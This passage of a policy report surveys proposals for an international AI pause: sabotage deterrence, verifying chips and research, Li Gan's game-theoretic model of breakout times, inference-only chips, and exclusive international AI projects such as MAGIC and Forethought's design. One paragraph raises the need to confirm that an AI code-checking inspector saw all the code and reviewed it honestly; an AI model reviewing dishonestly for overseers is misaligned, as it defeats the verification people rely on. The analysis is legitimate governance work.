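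It is also unclear what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to target "destabilizing" projects and leave consumer services alone, but a company may train its next model in the same data centre that runs its chatbot. They suggest inspections to tell the two apart and a public understanding of how each side would respond, but they don't name a level of compute or capability that would justify sabotage. A state might therefore cross a rival's limit by accident, or attack a harmless project. Under a treaty limit such as 10^24 FLOP, both sides would at least know what was allowed.

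Secret sabotage makes this confusion worse. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for an attack. But sabotage will not deter a government that mistakes it for a bug. A government may also blame its rival for a real bug and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

A threat to attack is more believable when the attack is less likely to start a war. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 10% chance of destroying its country, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing that. The attack then removes about five percentage points of risk. If nuclear war would be just as bad, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of starting one is below about 5%. A hidden cyberattack might be below that threshold. A missile strike on American or Chinese soil probably would not be, so the other side might not believe the threat.

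*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related objection that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The strategy itself could contribute to this, because Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and hostile small states. Security good enough to do that would make some kinds of sabotage harder for a major power too. They recommend that states agree not to harden their data centres against attack, but a company can hardly secure its networks against everyone except Chinese intelligence.

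The threat of sabotage is most believable against a small holdout that can't strike back, though an embargo on chips might stop that country without sabotage. Neither measure is reliable against a nuclear power with its own chip factories.

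## How a pause could be checked, how long it would hold and how it would end

A treaty or a threat of sabotage can work for long only if governments can tell what is happening in each other's data centres. Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, whether anyone is using them to train a forbidden model, and whether scientists are still doing forbidden research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists harder things that governments might want to check, such as a company's safety tests and its models' tendencies. A halt is simpler to check because inspectors only have to detect an activity, not judge whether it is safe.

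How hard it is to check a pause depends on how small a violation inspectors must catch. In an interview with Nautilus, William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months to train. He compares hiding such a run to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of just the Mona Lisa. But Scher and colleagues want to forbid much smaller runs. Even if Astra's chips were no faster than H100s and sat idle half the time, four months of training would use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times their limit.

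### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. ASML makes only about 60 of its lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, concludes that fairly light monitoring of a few key suppliers would be enough to prevent a secret supply chain. China is the most likely exception because it has been trying to make everything itself, but Fithian says it still needs some foreign components.

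To count chips already sold, Fithian relies on paperwork. Manufacturers and buyers record their sales, and companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to claim large deductions. Smuggled chips are less likely to appear in these records. The lower estimate for smuggled chips in China is 100,000 H100s, about as many as Astra needed, so missing them all would leave a serious gap in the count. But a frontier run would still require someone to bring most of them together, and spy agencies can probably find data centres a tenth that size.

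### Telling training from ordinary use

During a pause, most registered chips would go on running existing models for customers, which engineers call inference. The same chips can usually train new models too, so counting them wouldn't show which they were doing. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data as they adjust the parameters of one model, while in inference, small groups of chips each run a copy of a finished model. Inspectors could therefore limit how fast chips exchange data, as Article VII of the treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* suggests.

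Engineers are also working on ways to check the computation itself. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a demanding standard for them. Its author would be confident that the checks substantially slowed training only if engineers achieved at least one of these:

- The chips can account for more than 95% of their computation.
- Operators wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a training run.
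- Inspectors recompute the model's answers closely enough to leave less than 0.01% of the room that hidden data could otherwise use.

The author knew of no demonstration that met any of these thresholds. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more optimistic and describes approaches that should work, but urges governments to invest in them now to reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise. The two views can both be right, because these approaches could be sound even though no one has demonstrated them yet.

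Governments that wanted to pause sooner would have to use cruder methods. Under *Article VII*, operators would switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check well enough, and inspectors would confirm on site that they stayed off. This is reliable, but customers would lose the services those chips provide. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with broad access to the buildings and permission to read messages and work logs. That requires no new technology, but it would expose commercial and perhaps military secrets, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe raise. A government might accept a device that reported only whether chips were training, but still refuse to let a rival's officials read its companies' messages.

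### Checking research

Forbidden research is the hardest of the three to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s could do that much computing in about a day and a half. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

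But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need a test big enough to notice. The people are also easier to watch than the computers. Scher thinks that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant, and lists 28 ways to check on them or make violations less likely. Several have a long record in other fields:

- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.
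- **Resident inspectors.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- **Interviews and surprise visits.** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, though no member has ever done so.

Newer methods include an AI that would read a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, to protect the laboratory's other secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the AI saw all the code and reviewed it honestly. They could also test the laboratory's models for gains in ability that its declared work didn't explain.

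Most of these methods suit known companies that generally obey the law, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. To find a secret state project, other countries would have to rely mostly on spies and defectors. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. AI systems may soon do most of this research. They are easier to copy and harder to find than human scientists, though governments could monitor them more closely without the same objections about privacy and rights.

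### Li Gan's model of a pause between rivals

Inspectors will not catch every violation immediately, so a pause also depends on how long a country has to respond after a rival starts cheating. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea when they aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. *AI breakout time* proposes a similar margin for AI, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how that margin would change during a pause.

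Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them, 10.6% in the main example, so it helps the follower less as the gap narrows. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

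Suppose the leader stops and the follower doesn't. If the follower's own research goes at a constant speed, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. As the gap narrows, diffusion fades and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. In the main example, which also lets research speed up, a follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to draw level. A country that paused alone would have twice as long as its lead suggests. But Gan took the 12 months from a proposal by the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to find how much diffusion it implied. The model shows what would make such a slow catch-up possible, but provides no evidence that China's would be that slow.

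Next, suppose that both countries agree to stop for 36 months while continuing their safety research. They then play the following game:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring.
3. Each secretly decides whether to keep the agreement or resume development.
4. If one cheats and the inspectors find out in time, the other can resume too, which leads to an open race. If they find out too late, the cheat gets the full benefit of its breakout.

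In Gan's model, each country gets 1 for surviving. Complete control of the outcome is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both advance. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. A successful breakout, in which one country advances while the other pauses, is worth 3.2 to the country that advances and 0.6 to the one that pauses. An open race is worth 1.0 to each. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

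Monitoring can change that if it deters cheating without outweighing the benefit of the pause. A country gets 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time. It therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a monitoring burden greater than 1.5. In the example, that limit allows enough monitoring to expose cheating after 18 months on average, which gives a 32% chance of exposing it within 6.9 months. The pause can therefore hold only while each country has at least 6.9 months to respond. More generally, cooperation is possible when the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is no greater than what either country gains by cooperating.

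The trouble is that this response time shrinks. During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has the same distance to cover as one that started on the first day, and far more computing power with which to cover it. As its catch-up time falls, the countries need more monitoring to deter it:

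| Months since the pause began | Months the follower would need to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Value of an open race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, and both governments would rather race. Even before then, the monitoring only makes cheating not worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. People who think a single breakout could end in extinction would want a much higher chance of detection. Unless monitoring became cheaper, its cost would then exceed the value of the pause sooner.

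### What the 18.9 months depends on

Gan doesn't present month 18.9 as an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. Nobody knows what value governments put on survival or control, and the cost of monitoring in the example is invented. The result changes a lot when some of the inputs change, and hardly at all with others:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
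| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Can't begin |
| The country that detects cheating needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does all its own research | Can't begin |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in an open race | 10.8 |
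| Growing compute also makes a breakout by the leader faster | 12.4 |
| The agreement makes the follower match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Development without a pause would be half as fast | 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring matters most for policy, because governments can reduce it by paying for better tools. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold almost to its planned end.

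The model also assumes, questionably, that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the point at which the leader stopped. In the main example, the follower gets ahead if it cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts with more computing power and is still first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it, perhaps militarily, before then.

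Greater fear of AI can make a pause easier or harder to hold. If breaking out alone carried a risk of catastrophe above 34%, and nothing else in the example changed, each country would prefer a joint pause to winning alone. That would be an assurance game, with no temptation to cheat that needs deterring. But extreme danger can also weaken the threat to restart development. In a version where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, Gan finds that the leader would rather let a cheating follower win than race against it. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until safety research has made a race less deadly. In this version, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

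The response time shrinks in every variation in which the countries have any time to respond, so this result is more robust than the date. It is a serious problem for long pauses, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China stop for five years starting in 2035. But the result depends on computing power continuing to grow, which an agreement could forbid.

### A pause built into the hardware

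In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but restrict operations that training requires. Some could have a single approved model built into their circuits. Chips with a built-in model exist but don't sell well because the model is soon outdated, and a pause would remove that drawback. Companies would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers suggest that some training-capable chips could remain in "scientific preserves" under international control, for research that everyone can see.

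This would remove the main cause of Gan's time limit. A follower's catch-up time falls because it has more computing power to cheat with each month. That growth would stop if no new training-capable chips were made, and catching up might even take longer as old chips failed. The benefit would begin when factories stopped making training-capable chips, even before the replacements were ready.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only replacement chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. Some chips now sold for inference could probably train models without much extra work, so manufacturers would have to design new ones to be bad at training. Until those were available, a fixed stock of old chips would have to meet growing demand for AI services, and governments would come under pressure to restart production.

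Those old chips are the biggest gap in the plan because they would remain in data centres for years, and inspectors would still have to find them and check how they were being used. The researchers admit in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough enough count. Stopping production also adds little to the response time at first. In one of Gan's calculations for a leader that pauses alone, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3. If monitoring was too expensive on the first day, freezing chip production probably wouldn't make it affordable.

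The plan also needs both powers to agree. Fithian and Holliday study only the case in which the United States and China each want to pause, provided that the other does. Fithian thinks that controls on components could greatly slow an unwilling superpower but would be much less likely to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race. It finds no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and notes that the United States has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If neither country is fully committed to racing, an agreement is more plausible than it sounds. But a government that allows chip sales because they are profitable may also be reluctant to shut the factories.

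### Better algorithms during a pause

Under a freeze on chips, people could still find ways to train models with fewer of them. The researchers say in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Training has recently become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, the gains would be nearly as large as the fourfold yearly growth in computing power in Gan's example, and could bring back much of his time limit.

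The next table shows roughly how the inspectors' task would change. It assumes that matching GPT-6 Astra takes 100,000 chips today and that the training run always lasts the same number of months.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Chips needed after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as now | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |
| A third as fast | 48,000 | 16,000 | 2,600 |
| A tenth as fast | 80,000 | 58,000 | 33,000 |

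The top row is probably too pessimistic, since efficiency gains may run out and the pause would prevent many of the large experiments that researchers need. A copy of Astra would also give a country little that it didn't already have, and a better model would require more chips. Still, inspections that could reliably find 10,000 chips would soon be inadequate if research continued at its present speed.

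If research effort fell to a tenth of its present level, the top of Scher's range, and progress fell in proportion, the bottom row would apply. But progress might well fall by less. Gan assumes that research runs at half speed with a quarter of the computing power. If effort works the same way, a tenth of the effort would give about a third of the progress. The middle row would then apply, and violations would become hard to find towards the end of the decade. A ten-year pause would therefore need restrictions on research as well as chips, and people who object to restricting research would have to accept a shorter pause.

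Inference-only chips could also speed up this research. Holliday points out in Nautilus that they would prevent AI from improving itself by training new models. But existing models might still work out better training methods, and factories would be producing more and more chips to run them. Some of the chips could be designed to run only approved models, and inspectors could monitor what people ask those models to do.

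### Compute overhang

Many critics of a pause worry most about the jump in capability when it ends. In Gan's example, without a pause, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. After a 36-month pause in which computing power kept growing, the same progress takes less than four months.

But in the same example, the 36-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 2.3%. Each year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability, which more than makes up for the rush. The 2.3% figure also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow makes the other's AI harmless. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, a 24-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%. These figures come from a scenario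 built on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which is much more worried about AI than most governments are.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines how a pause affects risk when compute keeps growing, leaving aside any benefit of safety research. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard while the developer waits, but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, because a developer with more computing power spends fewer months with each dangerous model before moving on. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total risk, because the developer waits with a more dangerous model. On this account, the sudden jump after a pause, which critics fear, is an advantage of pausing early. But the calculation assumes that training twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month, and nobody has measured how the danger changes with speed.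 If people need a certain amount of time to find and repair faults, the danger would rise faster than the speed, and the jump could make a pause harmful.

The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could lead to very fast progress once an international agreement ends. The danger is much greater if the agreement collapses, because governments that end it deliberately could raise the limit on training compute in small steps. The hardwired pause offers some protection against a collapse, because factories would need time to make the extra training chips. It wouldn't stop developers from immediately using any better algorithms they had stockpiled.

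### Conditions for lifting the restrictions

Most people who want a pause also want the benefits of advanced AI eventually, so an agreement needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment. None defines a point at which its purpose is complete and the whole treaty lapses. They mostly deal with one country wanting to leave early.

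Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. A good one would reflect the real level of danger, leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to join, make it obvious when someone has met it, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke puts accuracy about the danger first, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The options differ mainly in which standards they sacrifice:

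| When restrictions end | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When every member consents | No dispute about whether they have ended | One member can prolong them after the danger has passed |
| On a fixed date, unless members renew them | Everyone knows the date, and other treaties have done this | The date may have nothing to do with safety |
| For one country, when it withdraws after an extraordinary event | Governments are more willing to join | Members may dispute whether the event justifies leaving |
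| When a council of experts approves | The decision can follow the evidence | Governments may not accept the experts' view of the risks |
| When researchers solve a set list of problems | The council has a narrower question to answer | The list may leave out what matters most |

An expert council could compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government might care more about unemployment, or accept a risk that the experts would not. Companies would also spend a lot of money on meeting the letter of any condition, and other groups might try to prolong the agreement after AI had become safe to build.

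Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Leaving the hardest argument, over those conditions, until researchers know more should make the agreement easier to sign, but governments would be signing without knowing what they will later have to prove.

In Gan's model, a fixed end date also protects the last part of a pause, because a breakout can't succeed once the follower needs more time to catch up than remains before the leader restarts. In the main example, a pause of slightly less than a year would be safe from the follower even with almost no monitoring. A second year would not be, because by then the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. But developers who expected the pause to end on time could spend its last months preparing to race, so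 the agreement might have to restrict those preparations.

Finke suggests that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice and would require the country to surrender its large chip clusters. Their terms would give everyone else more time to respond, but a government that felt threatened might ignore those terms. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty, and the United Nations still doesn't recognise that withdrawal as legitimate.

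### Whether a pause would become permanent

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett worries that restrictions would last too long. He estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will adopt legal limits that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs.

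His worry has some basis, since neither PauseAI's proposal nor the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has an end date. A hardwired pause could also create a group that profits from keeping it. Its proposers warn in Mint that today's frontier developers could become privileged monopolists, and they would then have a reason to oppose new competitors. Factories that had spent ten years making inference-only chips would also need time and money to switch back.

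However, Barnett's range is one person's forecast, and he says a pause without an end date need not last forever. Many advocates of a long pause want it to end. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. A pause between rival powers also seems more likely to break down early than to last too long, because each government would keep wondering whether the other was cheating and neither could force the other to stay.

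Safeguards against a permanent pause also make it more likely to break down early, because they make it easier to leave. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would reject a pause that could lapse before alignment is solved. For governments less certain of the danger, a fixed term that both the United States and China must vote to renew is probably the best compromise. Neither country could keep the other in the pause beyond the agreed term, and each would know well in advance when the other might leave.

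## One international project with the sole right to build advanced AI

Governments that refuse to give up advanced AI might still agree to build it together. In an exclusive project, one international body would build advanced AI, and its members would forbid building it anywhere else. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded near Geneva in 1954. The name is misleading, because CERN doesn't stop anybody else from building an accelerator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that CERN's members pooled their money because accelerators had become very expensive.

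CERN's own work on AI also leaves room for competitors. In October 2026, it announced that it would develop Flare, a model for analysing particle collisions, with the French company Mistral. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that CERN wants to share such advances with the whole physics community, and any other laboratory may train a rival model. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) also uses CERN's name, but it calls for scientists to respond together to AI's recent successes in mathematics, not for a monopoly.

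An exclusive project also differs from an inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear plants but does not build them. The project would need inspectors to find forbidden work elsewhere, but its main job would be to develop AI.

### What members would get in return

Under a plain ban, a country gives up future AI in exchange for safety, which a government that doubts the danger values little. Members of an international project also get a share of the profits, access to the technology and some say over what gets built. This is a much better offer for most countries, because they have no frontier developer and little influence over the existing ones.

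A single project might also make cheating less rewarding. Under a ban, a cheater only has to pass the point where everyone else stopped to take the lead, but a project that kept advancing would be harder to overtake. However, this protection depends on the project continuing to build more capable AI, which people who want a pause are trying to prevent.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a model. Member countries would require cloud companies to refuse larger training runs, monitor one another, and deny AI chips to countries that stayed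 out. Narrow systems, such as those that detect fraud, would remain legal everywhere.

Scientists in the consortium would first try to match GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, using designs that people can understand and limit more easily. One candidate is a system that imitates human reasoning, so that its abilities stay within predictable bounds. If the scientists could prove the new models safe, they would slowly build more capable ones; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

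The consortium's first products would be narrow tools for science and medicine. Hausenloy and colleagues think it could share the resulting discoveries with every member, because giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose AI would come later, if at all, and members would share the profits from it equitably.

The consortium would be open to all countries, but its research would be secret. Scientists would work on computers cut off from the internet. They would undergo background checks, face prison for leaks, and be barred from similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that wide membership conflicts with tight security, and suggest that many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. A country that joined to gain access to the technology might therefore never get it.

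*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds a lower compute limit, above which companies would have to convince a regulator that their models were safe. The consortium would set the upper limit and revise it as training methods improved, so it would decide how much its potential competitors could do while also building AI itself. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress divided those jobs after critics accused the commission of neglecting safety. An AI consortium would have the same conflict of interest, and there would be no other developer to compare it with.

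Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address whether governments would accept their plan or how to enforce the ban. Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but no such treaty exists.

### Intelsat as a model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has worked out a less demanding design based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the United States could have built the network alone, and that its allies put no substantial pressure on it to share. But the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a network only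 for rich countries.

In 1962, Congress passed a law to start Intelsat, and two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first, and the interim rules guaranteed that its share would not fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5%, which meant at least some Europeans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, and a permanent agreement in 1973 cut the American share to at most 40%.

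Intelsat's history shows that a dominant country will sometimes share a valuable technology if it keeps control at the beginning. It is less useful as a guide to making a project exclusive. The Soviet Union launched a small rival network in 1971, and armed forces had their own satellites. Neither harmed Intelsat much, but an AI project would fail at its main purpose if it left a rival state, or its own members' armed forces, free to build superintelligence.

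### Forethought's design for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chipmakers depend on their companies. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares:

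| Who holds the shares | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules, including non-members | 10% |
| Later members, companies and individuals, who buy their shares | 23% |

Companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build models that it would own. Anyone else in a member country would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and would have to show that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

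That limit is a thousand times higher than the consortium's. The low estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the limit. Companies might therefore keep training models close to today's best without permission.

The project would develop AI faster than companies do now. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would bring AGI sooner. The project would then be far enough ahead to slow down, or stop for a few months at a time, when AI began to improve itself rapidly. This is a bet that a pause is most valuable late in development, much like the surgical pause in the 2023 debate. People who think today's models are already too close to the danger would hardly consider this a pause.

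China is not a founder because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it. But China would be invited to join later, and Taiwan is not a founder either, to make that easier. If China stayed out but gave up frontier training, it would still get cheap access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty.

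If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the project, because half of the 10% for countries that follow the rules is divided equally among them and half by population. If it then bought the entire 23% on sale, it would have about 24%, too little to block any decision by itself. China would be giving up its own frontier companies for a minority stake in a project that its main rival controls.

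### Who decides on a larger training run

Before the consortium's scientists could train a model with, say, ten times as much compute as their last one, they would have to prove the existing model safe. Miotti writes that the researchers and "world leaders" would need compelling evidence before they could build more powerful systems. The consortium would abort training if the new model showed dangerous abilities.

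Neither Miotti nor Hausenloy and colleagues give a voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the Chinese government accepted the evidence and the American government did not. The question might never come up, because Miotti concedes that experts don't yet know how to show that such systems are safe. Strictly applied, the consortium's rule would therefore stop its own work as well as everyone else's. But impatient members could lower the standard, and the design doesn't specify how many would have to agree.

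Under Forethought's plan, the United States could approve the run alone. Larger training runs aren't on the list of major decisions, so they need only a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold. The other founders would have some influence beforehand, because the project would need two-thirds of the votes to adopt a scaling policy, which sets the safeguards required at each level of capability. They could also use kill switches to shut down the data centres during the run. Releasing the finished model would be a major decision, requiring two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

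The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from making decisions alone. With 52%, it would need almost all of the other founders' votes, or support from later members. But shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The allies' only protection would then be the rule about six founders, which Forethought's draft treaty leaves out, possibly by mistake.

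### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have considered an exclusive project once before. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. That June, its representative Bernard Baruch offered to hand the technology over to a new United Nations agency. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the agency would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Countries could have used atomic energy peacefully under its supervision.

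All countries would first accept the agency's control, including inspections and a survey of their uranium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the system was working. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to avoid punishment for breaking the rules.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's terms, it would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. It expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the agency, which would have controlled part of Soviet industry.

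Better terms might not have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan that stopped it. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the two sides never agreed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

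*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that most researchers who apply this history to AI treat it as a warning. It cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Forethought's plan does this more openly than Baruch's did. Other countries would stop training frontier models at the start, while the United States would keep a majority of the votes and half of the data centres. Members would negotiate permanent terms no later than five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members could rely on a similar promise because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but a country that had controlled AGI for five years might no longer need anyone's agreement.

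China is in a better position than the Soviet Union was in 1946. It is only months behind the United States, and nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to disarm while the other kept a finished weapon. The two countries could open their data centres and give up their frontier projects in matching steps, which would avoid the dispute over who goes first. In other ways, AI is harder to bring under international control. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a government could hand over its best models and secretly keep copies. Companies also make money by selling AI, and there was no such trade in atomic bombs.

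### How to divide the benefits

The country in front has the most to lose by sharing, and terms that satisfy it may deter other countries. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose control of superintelligence is worth 100. If a race doesn't end in catastrophe, the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China has a 30% chance. Each country loses 100 in a catastrophe. A joint project carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and otherwise divides the 100 among its members.

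With a 52% share, the United States expects 0.9 × 52 − 10 = 36.8 from the project. From a race it expects 70(1 − r) − 100r, or 70 − 170r, where r is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. It therefore prefers the project if r is above about 20%. The table gives the same threshold for each country under two ways of sharing:

| How the project divides the benefits | The United States prefers it if r is above | China prefers it if r is above |
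|---|---|---|
| Forethought's shares, if China buys none (52% and 0.9%) | 20% | 30% |
| By population (4% and 17%) | 45% | 19% |

Hausenloy and colleagues want "equitable" sharing of the benefits. Dividing them by population is only one way to interpret that, but it would suit China and be a very bad deal for the United States. Forethought's shares would suit the United States at China's expense. Under either split, at least one country would join only if it thought a race was extremely dangerous. A government that believed this might also accept a plain ban, so a share in the benefits can't replace concern about the risk.

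Forethought thinks the United States has other reasons to join. Its partners would pay part of the cost, their scientists would be more willing to help, and their companies could promise it first access to new chips. The partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or sell to China instead. Forethought argues that these threats wouldn't have to be very believable to work, because the United States would give up so little by joining. But in that case, its allies would have little real control.

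American leaders would find the project more attractive if they expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, so Forethought suggests making them more aware of that possibility. But leaders who expected this might instead decide to build superintelligence alone and as fast as possible. This is the "valley of doom" that some advocates of slowing down already fear.

### Buying out the companies

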